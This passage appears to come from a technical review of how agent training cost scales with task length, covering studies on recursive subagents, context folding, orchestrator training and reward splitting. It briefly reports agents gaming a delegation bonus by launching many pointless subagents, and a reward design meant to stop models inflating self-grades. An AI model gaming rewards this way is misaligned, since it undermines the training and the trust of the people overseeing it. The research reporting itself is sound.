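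A constant-factor saving can produce the same pattern. If flat training on a task of H pieces takes H² units and a split method takes a fifth of that, a budget of 40,000 units covers 200 pieces with flat training and about 447 with splitting. Both methods then succeed at 100 pieces, but only the split method succeeds at 300.

None of the four studies measured an exponent in H at matched compute. The combination lock experiment came closest because it varied length 16-fold under the same rules. However, Park and colleagues gave both networks the same number of updates at every length and measured how often they succeeded, not how much computation each needed to reach a fixed success rate. The kitchen tasks differ in content as well as length, and the NetHack curves show progress on a single game during training, not how the training needed changes with task length.

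These studies also didn't include short training attempts that start partway through a task, which the first section identified as the main hope for a better exponent. Park and colleagues' agents learned from recordings, and the agents in the other three studies trained on whole attempts. In those three, splitting could reduce the number of attempts needed, but each attempt still had to cover the full task.

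## Experiments that vary only the length of a language model's task

Longer tasks usually differ from shorter ones in more than length. For example, the chained problems of Motwani and colleagues, and similar ones in *R-Horizon* (2025), also require the model to use earlier answers in later problems, which a single problem doesn't. To measure how the number of attempts, N, depends on length alone, researchers need tasks in which every step follows the same rules. Several groups built such tasks for language models in 2026.

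### Puzzles with more empty cells

Kim and colleagues used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. In Sudoku, an agent that fills one cell per turn needs more turns when more cells are empty. Emptying cells also removes clues, which can make the remaining cells harder to work out, so they kept the type of reasoning the same at every length.

Reinforcement learning worked on the shorter puzzles. At the third and fourth difficulty levels, which have 20 to 30 empty cells, performance collapsed during training, according to WisPaper's summary of the study, *The Hidden Wall* (2026). Kim and colleagues blame rare successes and poor credit assignment. An attempt that fills 29 cells correctly and gets the last one wrong counts as a failure, so training makes all 30 moves less likely. When successes are rare, they reinforce the correct moves too seldom to offset this.

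A collapsed run gives no value for N because further attempts don't help. The experiment therefore shows that flat training can fail beyond some length but doesn't give a scaling exponent.

Macro-actions, which let the agent fill several cells in a turn, stabilised training. So did subgoals, such as a reward for completing one 3 × 3 block. According to WisPaper, macro-actions worked better when the model chose how many cells to fill than when the number was fixed. Neither method needs a subagent or a fresh context.

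Macro-actions that fill three cells per turn can reduce N by a constant factor if N grows as a power of the number of turns, and by much more if N grows exponentially. For example, an agent that succeeds once in a million attempts over 30 turns would succeed once in a hundred over 10, if it gets a group of three cells right as often as it used to get one. But if it makes as many mistakes per cell as before, its success rate doesn't change, and any benefit has to come from better credit assignment.

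Kim and colleagues also found "horizon generalization", meaning that agents trained with these remedies could handle longer tasks than any they had trained on. According to WisPaper, training on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells carried over to puzzles with 45 because the agent had become accurate at each step. If its accuracy per step stays the same, an agent that solves 90% of 25-cell puzzles should solve about 83% of 45-cell ones. The training did not carry over to puzzles that needed a new solving technique.

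### Changing the algorithm instead of the task

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, ran a similar test with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells and rewarded the model only for finishing a puzzle. They compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which make random changes to all of a model's weights, score each altered copy, and shift the weights towards the changes that scored best. With equal computation, the two approaches were competitive at 5 and 10 cells. At 15 cells, evolution strategies solved four more of the 32 test puzzles than the best run of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which is a lead of 12.5 percentage points.

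Their explanation is that a reinforcement learning update adds up one noisy term for every action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, H. An evolution strategy tests one random change to the model per attempt, however many actions the attempt contains. By this argument, ordinary reinforcement learning needs batches that grow in proportion to H, the same rate that Motwani and colleagues derived for a curriculum. The argument assumes that no single action affects the result much, which is doubtful when one mistake can ruin an attempt. Evolution strategies also can't learn if every changed copy of the model fails.

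Four puzzles and one small model are thin evidence. If the result holds up, though, some of the extra training that longer tasks need is due to the training algorithm, and a better flat method could remove it without splitting the tasks.

### Perfect at four steps, lost at sixteen

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found much worse transfer from short tasks to long ones. The agents carried out chains of operations on tables, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the agent saw all the tables produced so far and two possible operations, and had to choose the right operation and write its command. The environment rejected wrong commands without changing the tables, and the agent could issue up to twice as many commands as the task required.

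The group trained the model by imitation, giving it the correct action for each situation. The table shows how many of 20 test tasks a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks only | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Tasks of the tested length | 20 | 20 | 17 |

Accumulating mistakes don't fully explain the failure of the model trained on 4-step tasks. In a separate test, the group put that model in a correct state before every decision of a 16-step task. It chose correctly 79 times out of 80 in the first four steps, then 60, 49 and 42 times out of 80 in the following blocks of four, with the last score little better than a coin toss. If it had kept its early accuracy, it would have finished about 82% of 16-step tasks.

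Each training set contained 800 single actions, taken from 200 tasks of 4 steps, 100 of 8 steps or 50 of 16 steps. The model trained on 16-step tasks therefore had no more examples or updates than the others, and its examples came from fewer tasks. But those examples included more tables, so the model processed more text and used more computation.

The group's learning curves give a rough estimate of how training needs grew with task length. To complete 95% of tasks without retries, a model needs about 98.7% accuracy per step over 4 steps, 99.4% over 8 and 99.7% over 16. In checks every 20 updates, the model first reached these levels after 40 updates for 4-step tasks and 80 for 8-step tasks, and had not quite reached the 16-step level after 100. At eight actions per update, 40 updates on 4-step tasks and 80 on 8-step tasks both equal 80 complete tasks. The number of tasks, N, therefore stayed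 constant between these two lengths, and the number of training actions grew in proportion to task length, H. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run per length and ten test tasks, and it applies to learning from demonstrations.

### What the agent sees

The model trained on 4-step tasks did far better when it saw the contents of only the tables needed for the next operation. With no further training, it completed all 20 of the 8-step tasks and 18 of the 16-step ones. It already had the skill it needed, but couldn't use it when its input was unfamiliar.

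This view also gave the model a hint, because the evaluator selected the tables knowing which operation was correct. To control for that, the group told the model the names of the needed tables in both views. The model then completed 7 of 20 tasks when it could see every table and 19 of 20 when it could see only the relevant contents.

A simpler rule, which requires no knowledge of the answer, is to show the model the two newest tables. This raised its accuracy on individual steps of 16-step tasks from 72% to 92%, but it still completed only 4 of 20 tasks, close to the number expected from 92% accuracy over 16 steps without retries. The model's input averaged 430 tokens on these tasks, barely more than the 396 on 4-step tasks. Keeping the context short therefore removed much of the unfamiliarity, but the agent still had to get just as many decisions right.

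The amount of text was not the main difficulty either. Adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step tasks lengthened the input from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but completions fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

In each of three runs, a model trained on 16-step tasks with only the relevant contents visible completed all 50 test tasks in that view but none with every table visible. An 8-billion-parameter model completed 49 in the simplified view and none in the full one. An agent trained on subtasks that show only relevant information may similarly fail when it has to work with the whole project in view.

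Larger models may have less trouble. A 27-billion-parameter model completed 16 of 20 long tasks with every table visible and no training on these workflows. Nie and colleagues didn't test whether training this model on short table tasks helps it with long ones, but they did train it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training on short experiments only, it completed 26 of 30 short attempts and 5 of 30 long ones. Training on mixed lengths raised its agreement with the reference actions on long experiments from 66% to 81%, but it still completed only 5 of 30. The long experiments covered different material and the two training sets differed in size, so length was not the only variable.

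### Training on more of each attempt

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) kept the tasks the same and varied how much of each long attempt the model learned from. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 59,407 command-line sessions recorded from a stronger model, cutting the sessions off at four different lengths. They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

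| Tokens kept per session | Training hours | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 22 | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35 | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 51 | 110 | 26 |

Training time rose about fivefold when length increased fourfold, but results stopped improving at 12,000 tokens. Results on two other sets of tasks levelled off at the same length.

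Cutting a session early removes the part where the teacher discovers and repairs its mistakes, so Dang and colleagues argue that training on longer sessions teaches a model to recover from errors. Their best example is a task to update an old Fortran program, where the build has to fail before the agent can repair it. The four models, ordered from shortest to longest training sessions, succeeded 2, 3, 3 and 7 times out of 8. The evidence across all tasks is weaker. By an automatic count, 78% of successes came after an error for the model trained on the shortest sessions, compared with 75% for the model trained on the longest.

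The group also found that the longest training could make agents too persistent. On a task using the Vim text editor, the 8,000-token model succeeded five times and averaged 13 rounds of commands per run, while the 16,000-token model succeeded three times and averaged 23. On a web-scraping task, the 16,000-token model often wrote a working script and then broke it while fixing a minor formatting issue.

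Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens gained 18 successes on some tasks and lost 19 on others. Dang and colleagues interpret this as better recovery cancelled out by over-persistence. But chance differences between two sets of eight attempts would produce roughly 30 such gains and losses in total, even if the models were equally good at every task. The levelling-off is therefore much better established than the claim that longer training makes the agent worse at tasks it could already solve.

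### Why short training carries over in some tasks

Kim and colleagues found that training on long tasks failed, while training on shorter tasks transferred to longer ones. Nie and colleagues found the opposite on both counts. One reason is that Nie and colleagues trained by imitation, which provides the correct action at every step, so the model doesn't have to find a successful sequence by itself. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which can fail on long tasks because the model succeeds too rarely, even when examples from those tasks would be useful.

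The tasks also differ in how closely their later stages resemble the training tasks. A Sudoku board stays the same size, and after 20 moves an agent solving a puzzle with 45 empty cells reaches boards with 25, like those it trained on. In the table tasks, the twelfth step always involves more tables than any 4-step task contains, so later steps are increasingly unlike those the agent trained on. The invoicing system is more like the table tasks, because an agent starting piece 18 has 17 finished pieces to deal with.

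*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* links this kind of transfer to policies that take the same actions toward a distant goal as toward a waypoint on the route. Sudoku suits such a policy because the correct digit for a cell doesn't depend on how many other cells are left, but database design often doesn't, because the best tables for piece 2 may be wrong for piece 14. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs cases in which learning over shorter horizons loses information needed for the best decision, even with unlimited data and a fully visible state.

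Training on short tasks doesn't guarantee success on longer ones, even when the task splits easily into subtasks. Any section of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so an agent can divide a route at waypoints along it and solve each section separately. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained models to find shortest paths. The models handled new maps but consistently failed on routes longer than those in training.

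### How much full-length training remains

In the successful training on 16-step table tasks, each training example was a single action, taken from a correct state somewhere in a long task. The model needed experience of late states, but it got that experience without attempting a whole task during training. Its success is therefore not evidence that agents need full-length attempts. For the invoicing agent, the equivalent would be short attempts that start from saved versions of the project at every stage, including the last few pieces.

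However, saved correct states don't prepare an agent for the consequences of its own mistakes. The ScienceWorld model trained on mixed lengths chose the reference action more often than the one trained on short experiments, but it completed 27 of 90 experiments, while the other completed 46. Agents may therefore still need some training on longer attempts, including failures and repairs.

Dang and colleagues provide some evidence that most training on long sessions is unnecessary once a model has learned from shorter ones. They first trained a model on sessions cut at 8,000 tokens, then continued with 16,000-token versions of a random half of the longer sessions. This model had 121 successes, compared with 110 for one trained at 16,000 tokens from the start. The second stage used a third as many sessions as the direct method, and the whole process took about 39 hours instead of 51.

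The amount of long-session data needed may grow with length, though. When the second stage used 12,000 tokens, training on a random quarter of the longer sessions gave 116 successes and training on three-quarters gave 118, a difference within the noise. At 16,000 tokens, the same increase in data raised successes from 111 to 122. If longer tasks require more full-length examples, and each example is also longer, the cost of this final stage grows faster than task length, as the moved-cost answer predicts. Two lengths are too few to estimate the rate of growth. Reinforcement learning could also need many more full-length attempts than imitation does, because the agent has to produce its own successes.

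## Experiments that train language-model agents to delegate

An agent that can hand subtasks to other agents has to learn when to do so, how to describe the subtask and how to use the result. Several groups have trained language models to do this, and others have split long tasks in training without delegating. Most compare methods after the same number of training steps, even though a step with subagents can use many times as much compute as one without.

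### A tree of agents

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models that can call copies of themselves. The agent acts by writing short Python programs, which can call a function that launches a subagent with its own goal and a fresh context. Subagents can launch further subagents, so an attempt forms an "execution tree" with the original task at its root. Every agent in the tree uses the same weights. A parent can launch subagents one after another or several at once.

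During training, every agent in the tree gets its own reward:

R = s + λ × (average s of the subagents it launched)

Here s, from 0 to 1, measures success at the agent's own task. The second term is a bonus for delegating subtasks that the subagents complete. With λ = 0.4, an agent that succeeds at its task and launches four subagents, three of which succeed, receives 1.3. The bonus uses the subagents' average success because, when it depended on the number that succeeded, the agent launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Its success rate then fell sharply after 40 training steps. The group set λ to zero in two of the three main experiments. One was the crafting game, where the untrained model already delegated enough to solve some tasks.

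GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but subagents in different trees usually have different tasks. The algorithm therefore subtracts the same baseline, the average reward of the root agents in the other attempts, from every agent's reward. It also weights the levels of the tree equally. If a batch contains 128 root agents and 1,280 subagents one level down, each subagent counts a tenth as much as a root agent. Otherwise the update would mostly reflect the subagents, and the root would be slow to learn how to divide the work.

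The group trained four versions on a crafting game for 100 steps each to test subtask rewards and weighting separately. The table shows their success rates.

| Reward for subagents | Levels weighted equally | No weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Success at their own subtask | 89% | 75% |
| Success of the root agent | 79% | 61% |

Subtask rewards added 10 to 14 percentage points, and weighting added 14 to 18, but recursive agents could learn most of the game from the final result alone. In this game, a program can check exactly whether a subagent made the right item, but for web research and long documents, the group had to use another language model to judge the subagents' work.

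### More success for more work

In the crafting game, the agent makes a target item from ingredients, some of which it must craft first. Easy tasks have 2 or 3 levels of recipes, medium tasks 4 to 6, and hard tasks 7 to 9. The group trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medium tasks only, once as a recursive agent and once as a flat one. Every task fit in the flat agent's context. A second experiment used web research questions that require a chain of searches.

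| Tasks | Flat: success | Recursive: success | Flat: actions | Recursive: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy crafting | 97% | 100% | 11 | 21 |
| Medium crafting | 87% | 98% | 60 | 109 |
| Hard crafting | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 5 | 121 |

The action counts cover only tasks that both agents solved, which excludes the hardest ones. Over all the crafting tasks, the recursive agent averaged about 1,100 actions per attempt, while the paper's repeated-sampling test implies about 115 for the flat agent. The web research result is less certain than the crafting results because it rests on 50 questions, of which the recursive agent answered 20 and the flat agent 12.

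Extra work at run time doesn't explain the whole gain. With 25 tries at each hard crafting task, the flat agent succeeded at least once on only 48% of the tasks, even though its tries together took about twice as many actions as the recursive agent used.

The hard tasks also provide some evidence about the scaling exponent. The recursive agent solved 88% of them without training on any, although it took about six times as many actions on them as on medium tasks. Over that range, the amount of training it needed did not rise with task length. The flat agent would have needed further training to reach 88%, but nobody has measured how much.

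Crafting suits this kind of transfer unusually well because every subtask is a smaller crafting task. The game lists each item's recipes and depth, which nearly gives the agent the division into subtasks. The prompt also includes a recommendation to delegate and a suggested number of actions for each level. This setup resembles the grid of identical rooms in which Jonsson and colleagues proved their savings. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks need different kinds of subtasks, such as retrieval, debugging and verification.

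The advantage also depended on how hard the task was. On a simple email-search task, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the flat agent caught up.

How much time delegation saves depends on whether subtasks can run in parallel. In the crafting game, 84% of subagent launches ran concurrently, and the recursive agent finished hard tasks 2.5 times faster than the flat agent. In web research, where each search usually depends on the last, only 1.6% of launches ran concurrently, and the recursive agent took about 18 times as long as the flat one. The invoicing system is closer to web research, since most of its pieces build on earlier ones.

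A third experiment used transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens with a training context of 32,000. The flat agent couldn't read a whole transcript, so it relied on keyword searches. It scored 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the recursive agent. This shows that delegation can get around a context limit, but the experiment isn't a fair test of how much training each method needs.

### Learning curves per unit of compute

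Gandhi and colleagues plot their learning curves against training steps. For both agents, each step covers 16 tasks with 8 attempts per task, but a recursive attempt includes the work of every subagent. Plotting the curves against compute would stretch the recursive curve to the right by the ratio of the recursive agent's compute per attempt to the other agent's.

The table gives rough estimates, based on the paper's token counts, of the recursive agent's cost as a multiple of the flat agent's on tasks that both solved.

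| Tasks | Actions | New tokens, with perfect caching | All tokens, with no caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy crafting | 1.9 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Medium crafting | 1.8 | about 4 | 0.23 |
| Hard crafting | 2.8 | about 10 | 0.14 |
| Web research | 23 | about 36 | 28 |

Without caching, the flat agent costs more than the recursive agent on long crafting tasks because it has to reread its history. With caching, the recursive agent costs more because each subagent has to read its own instructions. Training is closer to the cached case, since the update processes each agent's text only once. The cached figures leave out attention, and including it would narrow the gap on long tasks.

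On the medium crafting tasks used for training, 100 steps of recursive training take about as much compute as 180 to 430 steps of flat training. Plotted against compute instead of steps, the recursive curve would stretch about two- to fourfold. Recursive training might still be ahead, but only a longer flat run would show whether it is.

In web research, the recursive agent led the flat agent by more than 8 percentage points after 75 training steps. If its attempts used 23 to 36 times as much compute, those 75 steps used as much as about 1,700 to 2,700 of the flat agent's steps. With the compute that the flat agent used for 75 steps, the recursive agent would have completed only two or three and would probably have improved little. At equal compute, the flat agent would therefore lead at first, and the recursive agent would overtake it only if the flat agent stopped improving early enough.

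These estimates assume that attempts during training take as many actions as successful attempts afterwards, which could be badly wrong. For example, the flat agent may take far more than 5 actions on questions it can't answer. If it used all 100 actions it was allowed in training whenever it failed, it would average about 77 actions per attempt, and a recursive attempt, at 121 actions, would take less than twice as many. Recording the total tokens processed at each training step would remove most of this uncertainty.

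Each recursive training attempt still covers the whole task. Gandhi and colleagues ask how to train such agents when full attempts become too expensive to finish. The moved-cost answer predicts this problem.

### Folding finished work out of the context

In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let one agent open temporary branches to work on subtasks. The agent writes instructions for a subtask, works on it in a branch and returns a short result. The system then removes the branch's intermediate steps from the context and keeps the result. Branches run one at a time and can't contain further branches. The agent had a context of about 32,000 tokens and could use up to ten branches, for a total limit of about 327,000 tokens.

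The group trained a 36-billion-parameter model in this form and compared it with two flat agents, with contexts of 32,000 and 327,000 tokens, and with an agent that summarised its history whenever its context filled up. All four used the same base model, data and training settings.

| Agent after training | Research questions | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Flat, 327,000 tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% |
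| Summarising | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, outcome reward only | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with added penalties | 62.0% | 58.0% |

When both were trained with the same outcome reward, the folding agent did about as well as a flat agent with a context ten times longer. It solved 4 more of the 150 research questions and 5 fewer of the 500 coding tasks. Its lead on research grew after the researchers added penalties for doing too much work outside branches, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls. They gave the flat agent none of these penalties, though the one for failed tool calls could have applied to it too.

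The folding agent also improved more during training. Outcome rewards alone raised its score by 14.7 points on research and 7.2 on coding, compared with 6.2 and 2.2 for the long-context agent. Part of its larger gain was probably catching up, since it started 6 points behind on both and had to learn an unfamiliar way of working.

But outcome rewards didn't teach it to divide work well. During training with them, the share of coding attempts that finished within the context limit fell from 78% to 61%. With the penalties, that share rose to 96%.

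The flat agent probably had the advantage of more compute here, because both agents trained for 50 steps and Sun and colleagues report that each step took longer with the 327,000-token context. However, the folding agent made more tool calls, averaging 19 against 10 on research and 97 against 55 on coding. These results are fairly good evidence that splitting the context can lower the cost of training at a single task length without slowing learning.

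To test longer tasks, the group joined up to 50 easy questions into a single session. The folding agent's advantage grew with the number of questions, and it used an average of 33 branches for 50 questions, although it had trained with at most ten. But the questions were independent, so no branch depended on details from another. The group also used the same trained agent at every length, so the experiment measured how well its skills transfer to longer tasks, not how much training each length needs.

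### Training only the orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the developer Moonshot AI, describes a system in which reinforcement learning trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. The training algorithm treats their answers as observations, like the results of a web search.

One reason for this choice is credit assignment, since whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. The other is that subagents that kept changing would destabilize the orchestrator's training, as changing options do in hierarchical reinforcement learning. To save compute, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and then switched to larger ones.

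Freezing the subagents also reduces the computation needed for each update. By the earlier calculation, training on a token takes about four times as much computation as generating it. If frozen subagents write 99% of the text, an attempt takes only about a quarter of the computation it would take if all the agents learned from it. This reduction is the same factor at any task length as long as the subagents' share of the text stays the same, and each attempt still has to run the whole task. Frozen subagents can't learn to write better reports for the orchestrator, unlike the agents trained by Gandhi and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues.

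The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes the reverse arrangement, in which the main agent stays fixed and the subagents learn. For example, one search subagent earns a reward when its documents make the main agent more accurate than ordinary retrieval does.

Moonshot's orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added a bonus reward for launching subagents. This bonus alone would encourage it to launch many pointless ones, so Moonshot added a second bonus for completed subtasks. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result. Even after such training methods appeared, *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, listed creating subagents and combining their results among current models' main weaknesses.

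The system measures the length of an attempt in "critical steps". At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent, then adds up the stages:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch 100 subagents, and each works for 15 steps. The stage counts as 16 critical steps, although the agents take 1,501 steps in total. Kimi's announcement of the model describes a similar scale of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.

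Critical steps are a sensible measure of a user's waiting time, but not of an attempt's cost. A subagent that finishes before the slowest one adds nothing to the count, so a limit on critical steps does not discourage unnecessary parallel work. For the invoicing system, parallel work would reduce the count only slightly, because most pieces have to wait for earlier ones.

On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, K2.5 scored 78.4% with subagents and 60.6% without. A single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gain didn't require subagents. On a wider search task, subagents raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons are between different ways of running K2.5, so they don't measure how much training an agent without subagents would need to reach the same level.

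Moonshot has since lengthened single contexts as well. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with a million-token context, up from the 256,000 tokens used in K2.5's tests.

### Windows and time limits

*KLong* trains an agent without subagents to reproduce the code and results of research papers. The agent first learns to imitate recorded sessions from a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These sessions are too long for the context, so *KLong* cuts them into overlapping segments and repeats the task and the paper at the start of each.

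Imitation raised the agent's average score from 38.6 to 55.9 on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce. It also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. The average scores after these stages were 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6. An attempt that ran out of time could still earn partial credit, because a judge model scored its code against a detailed list of requirements.

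The six-hour stage brought the largest gain, but if every stage had the same number of attempts, it also accounted for up to half of all the time spent on attempts. *KLong* doesn't show that raising the limit gradually saved compute, because it reports no control run with the same total compute and a six-hour limit from the start. The limits also stayed well below the 12 hours or more that a full attempt can take.

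Time limits also added overhead. Most attempts started and stopped together, so the judge model received them all at once, and the machines that generate attempts sat idle while it scored them. The group reduced this overhead by starting part of the next round during scoring and carrying unfinished attempts over.

### Splitting only the reward

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, kept one agent and one continuous context but divided the reward. Their method, RLDS, uses a fixed list of subtasks for each kind of task, such as finding the right objects and reasoning correctly about a science experiment. After an attempt, the model grades its own performance on each subtask from 1 to 5 and names the turn that decided the outcome. The training algorithm then divides the attempt's reward R among the subtasks according to their grades g:

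share of subtask k = R × (g_k − 1) / (sum of g − 1 over all subtasks)

Suppose two attempts each earn a reward of 0.4. If the model grades the first attempt 5 for finding objects and 2 for reasoning, the reward is split into shares of 0.32 and 0.08. If the second attempt's grades are reversed, so are its shares. GRPO would treat the two attempts alike, but RLDS can reinforce the object search in the first and the reasoning in the second. RLDS concentrates each adjustment around the turn that the model named. The shares always add up to the original reward, so the model can't raise its total by grading itself generously.

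RLDS also retries some failed attempts from a chosen point, after the model writes down what went wrong. Each group contains six original attempts and up to three retries, while the GRPO baseline uses ten full attempts on most of the tasks. The table compares the two methods on four tasks.

| Task | Average turns | Change in time per training step | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked factual questions) | 5 | +126% | +1.9% (±5.1) |
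| DeepResearch (written reports) | 8 | +64% | +0.7% (±1.7) |
| FrozenLake (grid navigation) | 10 | +139% | +11.7% (±3.8) |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 38 | −11% | +26.7% (±4.8) |

Grading took between 22 and 26 seconds per training step on every task, so this overhead of splitting did not grow with task length here. GRPO needed 28 seconds per step to generate attempts for HotpotQA, only slightly longer than grading took, but 222 seconds for ScienceWorld. Most of the time saved on ScienceWorld came from retries, which took about 22% as long to generate as original attempts because they reused the earlier turns. Other methods that restart partway through a task could save time in the same way without splitting the reward.

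Terzolo and colleagues compare scores after equal numbers of training steps and leave a comparison at equal compute to future work. On FrozenLake, training took 10.3 hours with RLDS and 4.3 with GRPO, so GRPO could have taken about 2.4 times as many steps in the same time. Extra compute can't explain the gain on ScienceWorld, where RLDS scored higher after 29.1 hours than GRPO did after 32.7. It's unclear how much of that gain came from splitting the reward, because RLDS also trained the model to imitate its successful retries.

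### Matching compute

Comparing methods at equal training steps favours whichever does more work per step, which isn't always the method that splits tasks. Recursive agents probably used more compute than their non-recursive counterparts, while RLDS took less time on ScienceWorld.

Revealing a lower exponent would take the direct test described in the first section, which trains each method at several task lengths. Comparing methods at equal compute isn't enough. The crafting game would suit this test because its designers can set the depth of each task, but Gandhi and colleagues trained on only one range of depths. The table shows how far each study is from such a test.

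| Study | What the method splits | Lengths tested | Was training compute matched? | Could it show a change of exponent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Context and reward | Crafting tasks 2 to 9 levels deep, with training on 4 to 6 | No, the curves use training steps | No, but skills transferred to longer tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | Context, with penalties for poor splitting | 1 to 50 joined questions, with one trained agent | No, equal steps, and the long-context agent took longer per step | No, it tested transfer to longer tasks |
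| *Kimi K2.5* | Context, with training for the orchestrator only | Search tasks of varying difficulty | No, it compared ways of running one model | No |
| *KLong* | Context, with gradually longer attempts | Time limits of 2, 4 and 6 hours | No run at the full limit with equal compute | No |
| Terzolo and colleagues | Reward, with retries from partway through | Averages of 5, 8, 10 and 38 turns | No, equal steps | No, each length was a different kind of task |

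## Measurements of the costs that splitting adds

If the moved-cost answer is right, K(H), the added cost of splitting, grows faster than task length. K includes coordination (writing briefs, repeating background, reading results), integration (finding and fixing parts that pass alone but fail together) and full-length training. Most measurements of coordination and integration come from running agents not trained to delegate. These measurements are still relevant to training because every training attempt is a run, so if a team of agents uses three times as many tokens per run, each attempt costs about three times as much.

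Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from background that several agents have to read, messages between agents, and summaries of results. The overhead depends heavily on where developers divide the work. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because it already has the background.

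### Coordination on parallel tasks

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports that multi-agent systems used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, so if their tasks were similar, the multi-agent systems used roughly 3.75 times as many as a single agent.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which subagents could divide among themselves. Some of this gain may come from the team's extra tokens, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on the BrowseComp research questions.

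In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) studied questions about very long lists. Their main agent writes a script that launches subagents in parallel, each responsible for one or more entries. They identify rereading shared context as the largest recurring cost, although they didn't measure it. One of their example documents has 1,772 entries and 536,000 tokens. If each entry had a subagent that reread the whole document, the subagents would process about 950 million tokens, and doubling the list would quadruple that. Giving each subagent only its own entry and a few excerpts avoids most of this. Caching also reduces the cost, by up to 80% in earlier work they cite, but with a fixed percentage reduction the cost would still grow quadratically with the length of the list.

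Parallel work can also save time. Anthropic cut the time its team of agents took to research complex questions by up to 90% by running the subagents, and the searches within each one, in parallel instead of in sequence. But Anthropic warns in its 2026 guide that teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. Speed has some value in training, where chips can sit idle while long attempts finish, but it doesn't reduce the computation in each attempt.

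### Coordination on sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their answers. In others, they debated, reported to an orchestrator, or reported to an orchestrator and also messaged each other. The table shows the change in success rate relative to a single agent.

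| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Team with an orchestrator | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | +0.2% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | −3% | −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −39% |

Financial analysis has parts that separate agents can research at the same time, such as regulatory news and company filings. Crafting is a chain of steps, and every kind of team did much worse at it than a single agent. In one example, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned the recipe, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent.

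These results don't isolate the effect of sequential steps. The group found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, and the single agent was already above that level on crafting. That could explain why teams gained nothing there, but it hardly explains why they lost up to 70% of their successes. The budget probably explains more of the loss, since each team had the same total budget as the single agent and used part of it for messages. With a larger budget and training, delegation can help even with crafting. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents beat flat ones at a deeper crafting game, though they took nearly twice as many actions on medium tasks.

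Across all six sets, a single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Independent agents took 58% more turns in total, teams with an orchestrator took 285% more, and teams with both an orchestrator and direct messages took 515% more. The paper reports these overheads by kind of team, not by kind of task, so they can't show whether coordination adds more overhead when steps are sequential. They are safest to read as counts of turns, because the paper describes all the systems as matched on total tokens but elsewhere treats the extra turns as extra tokens.

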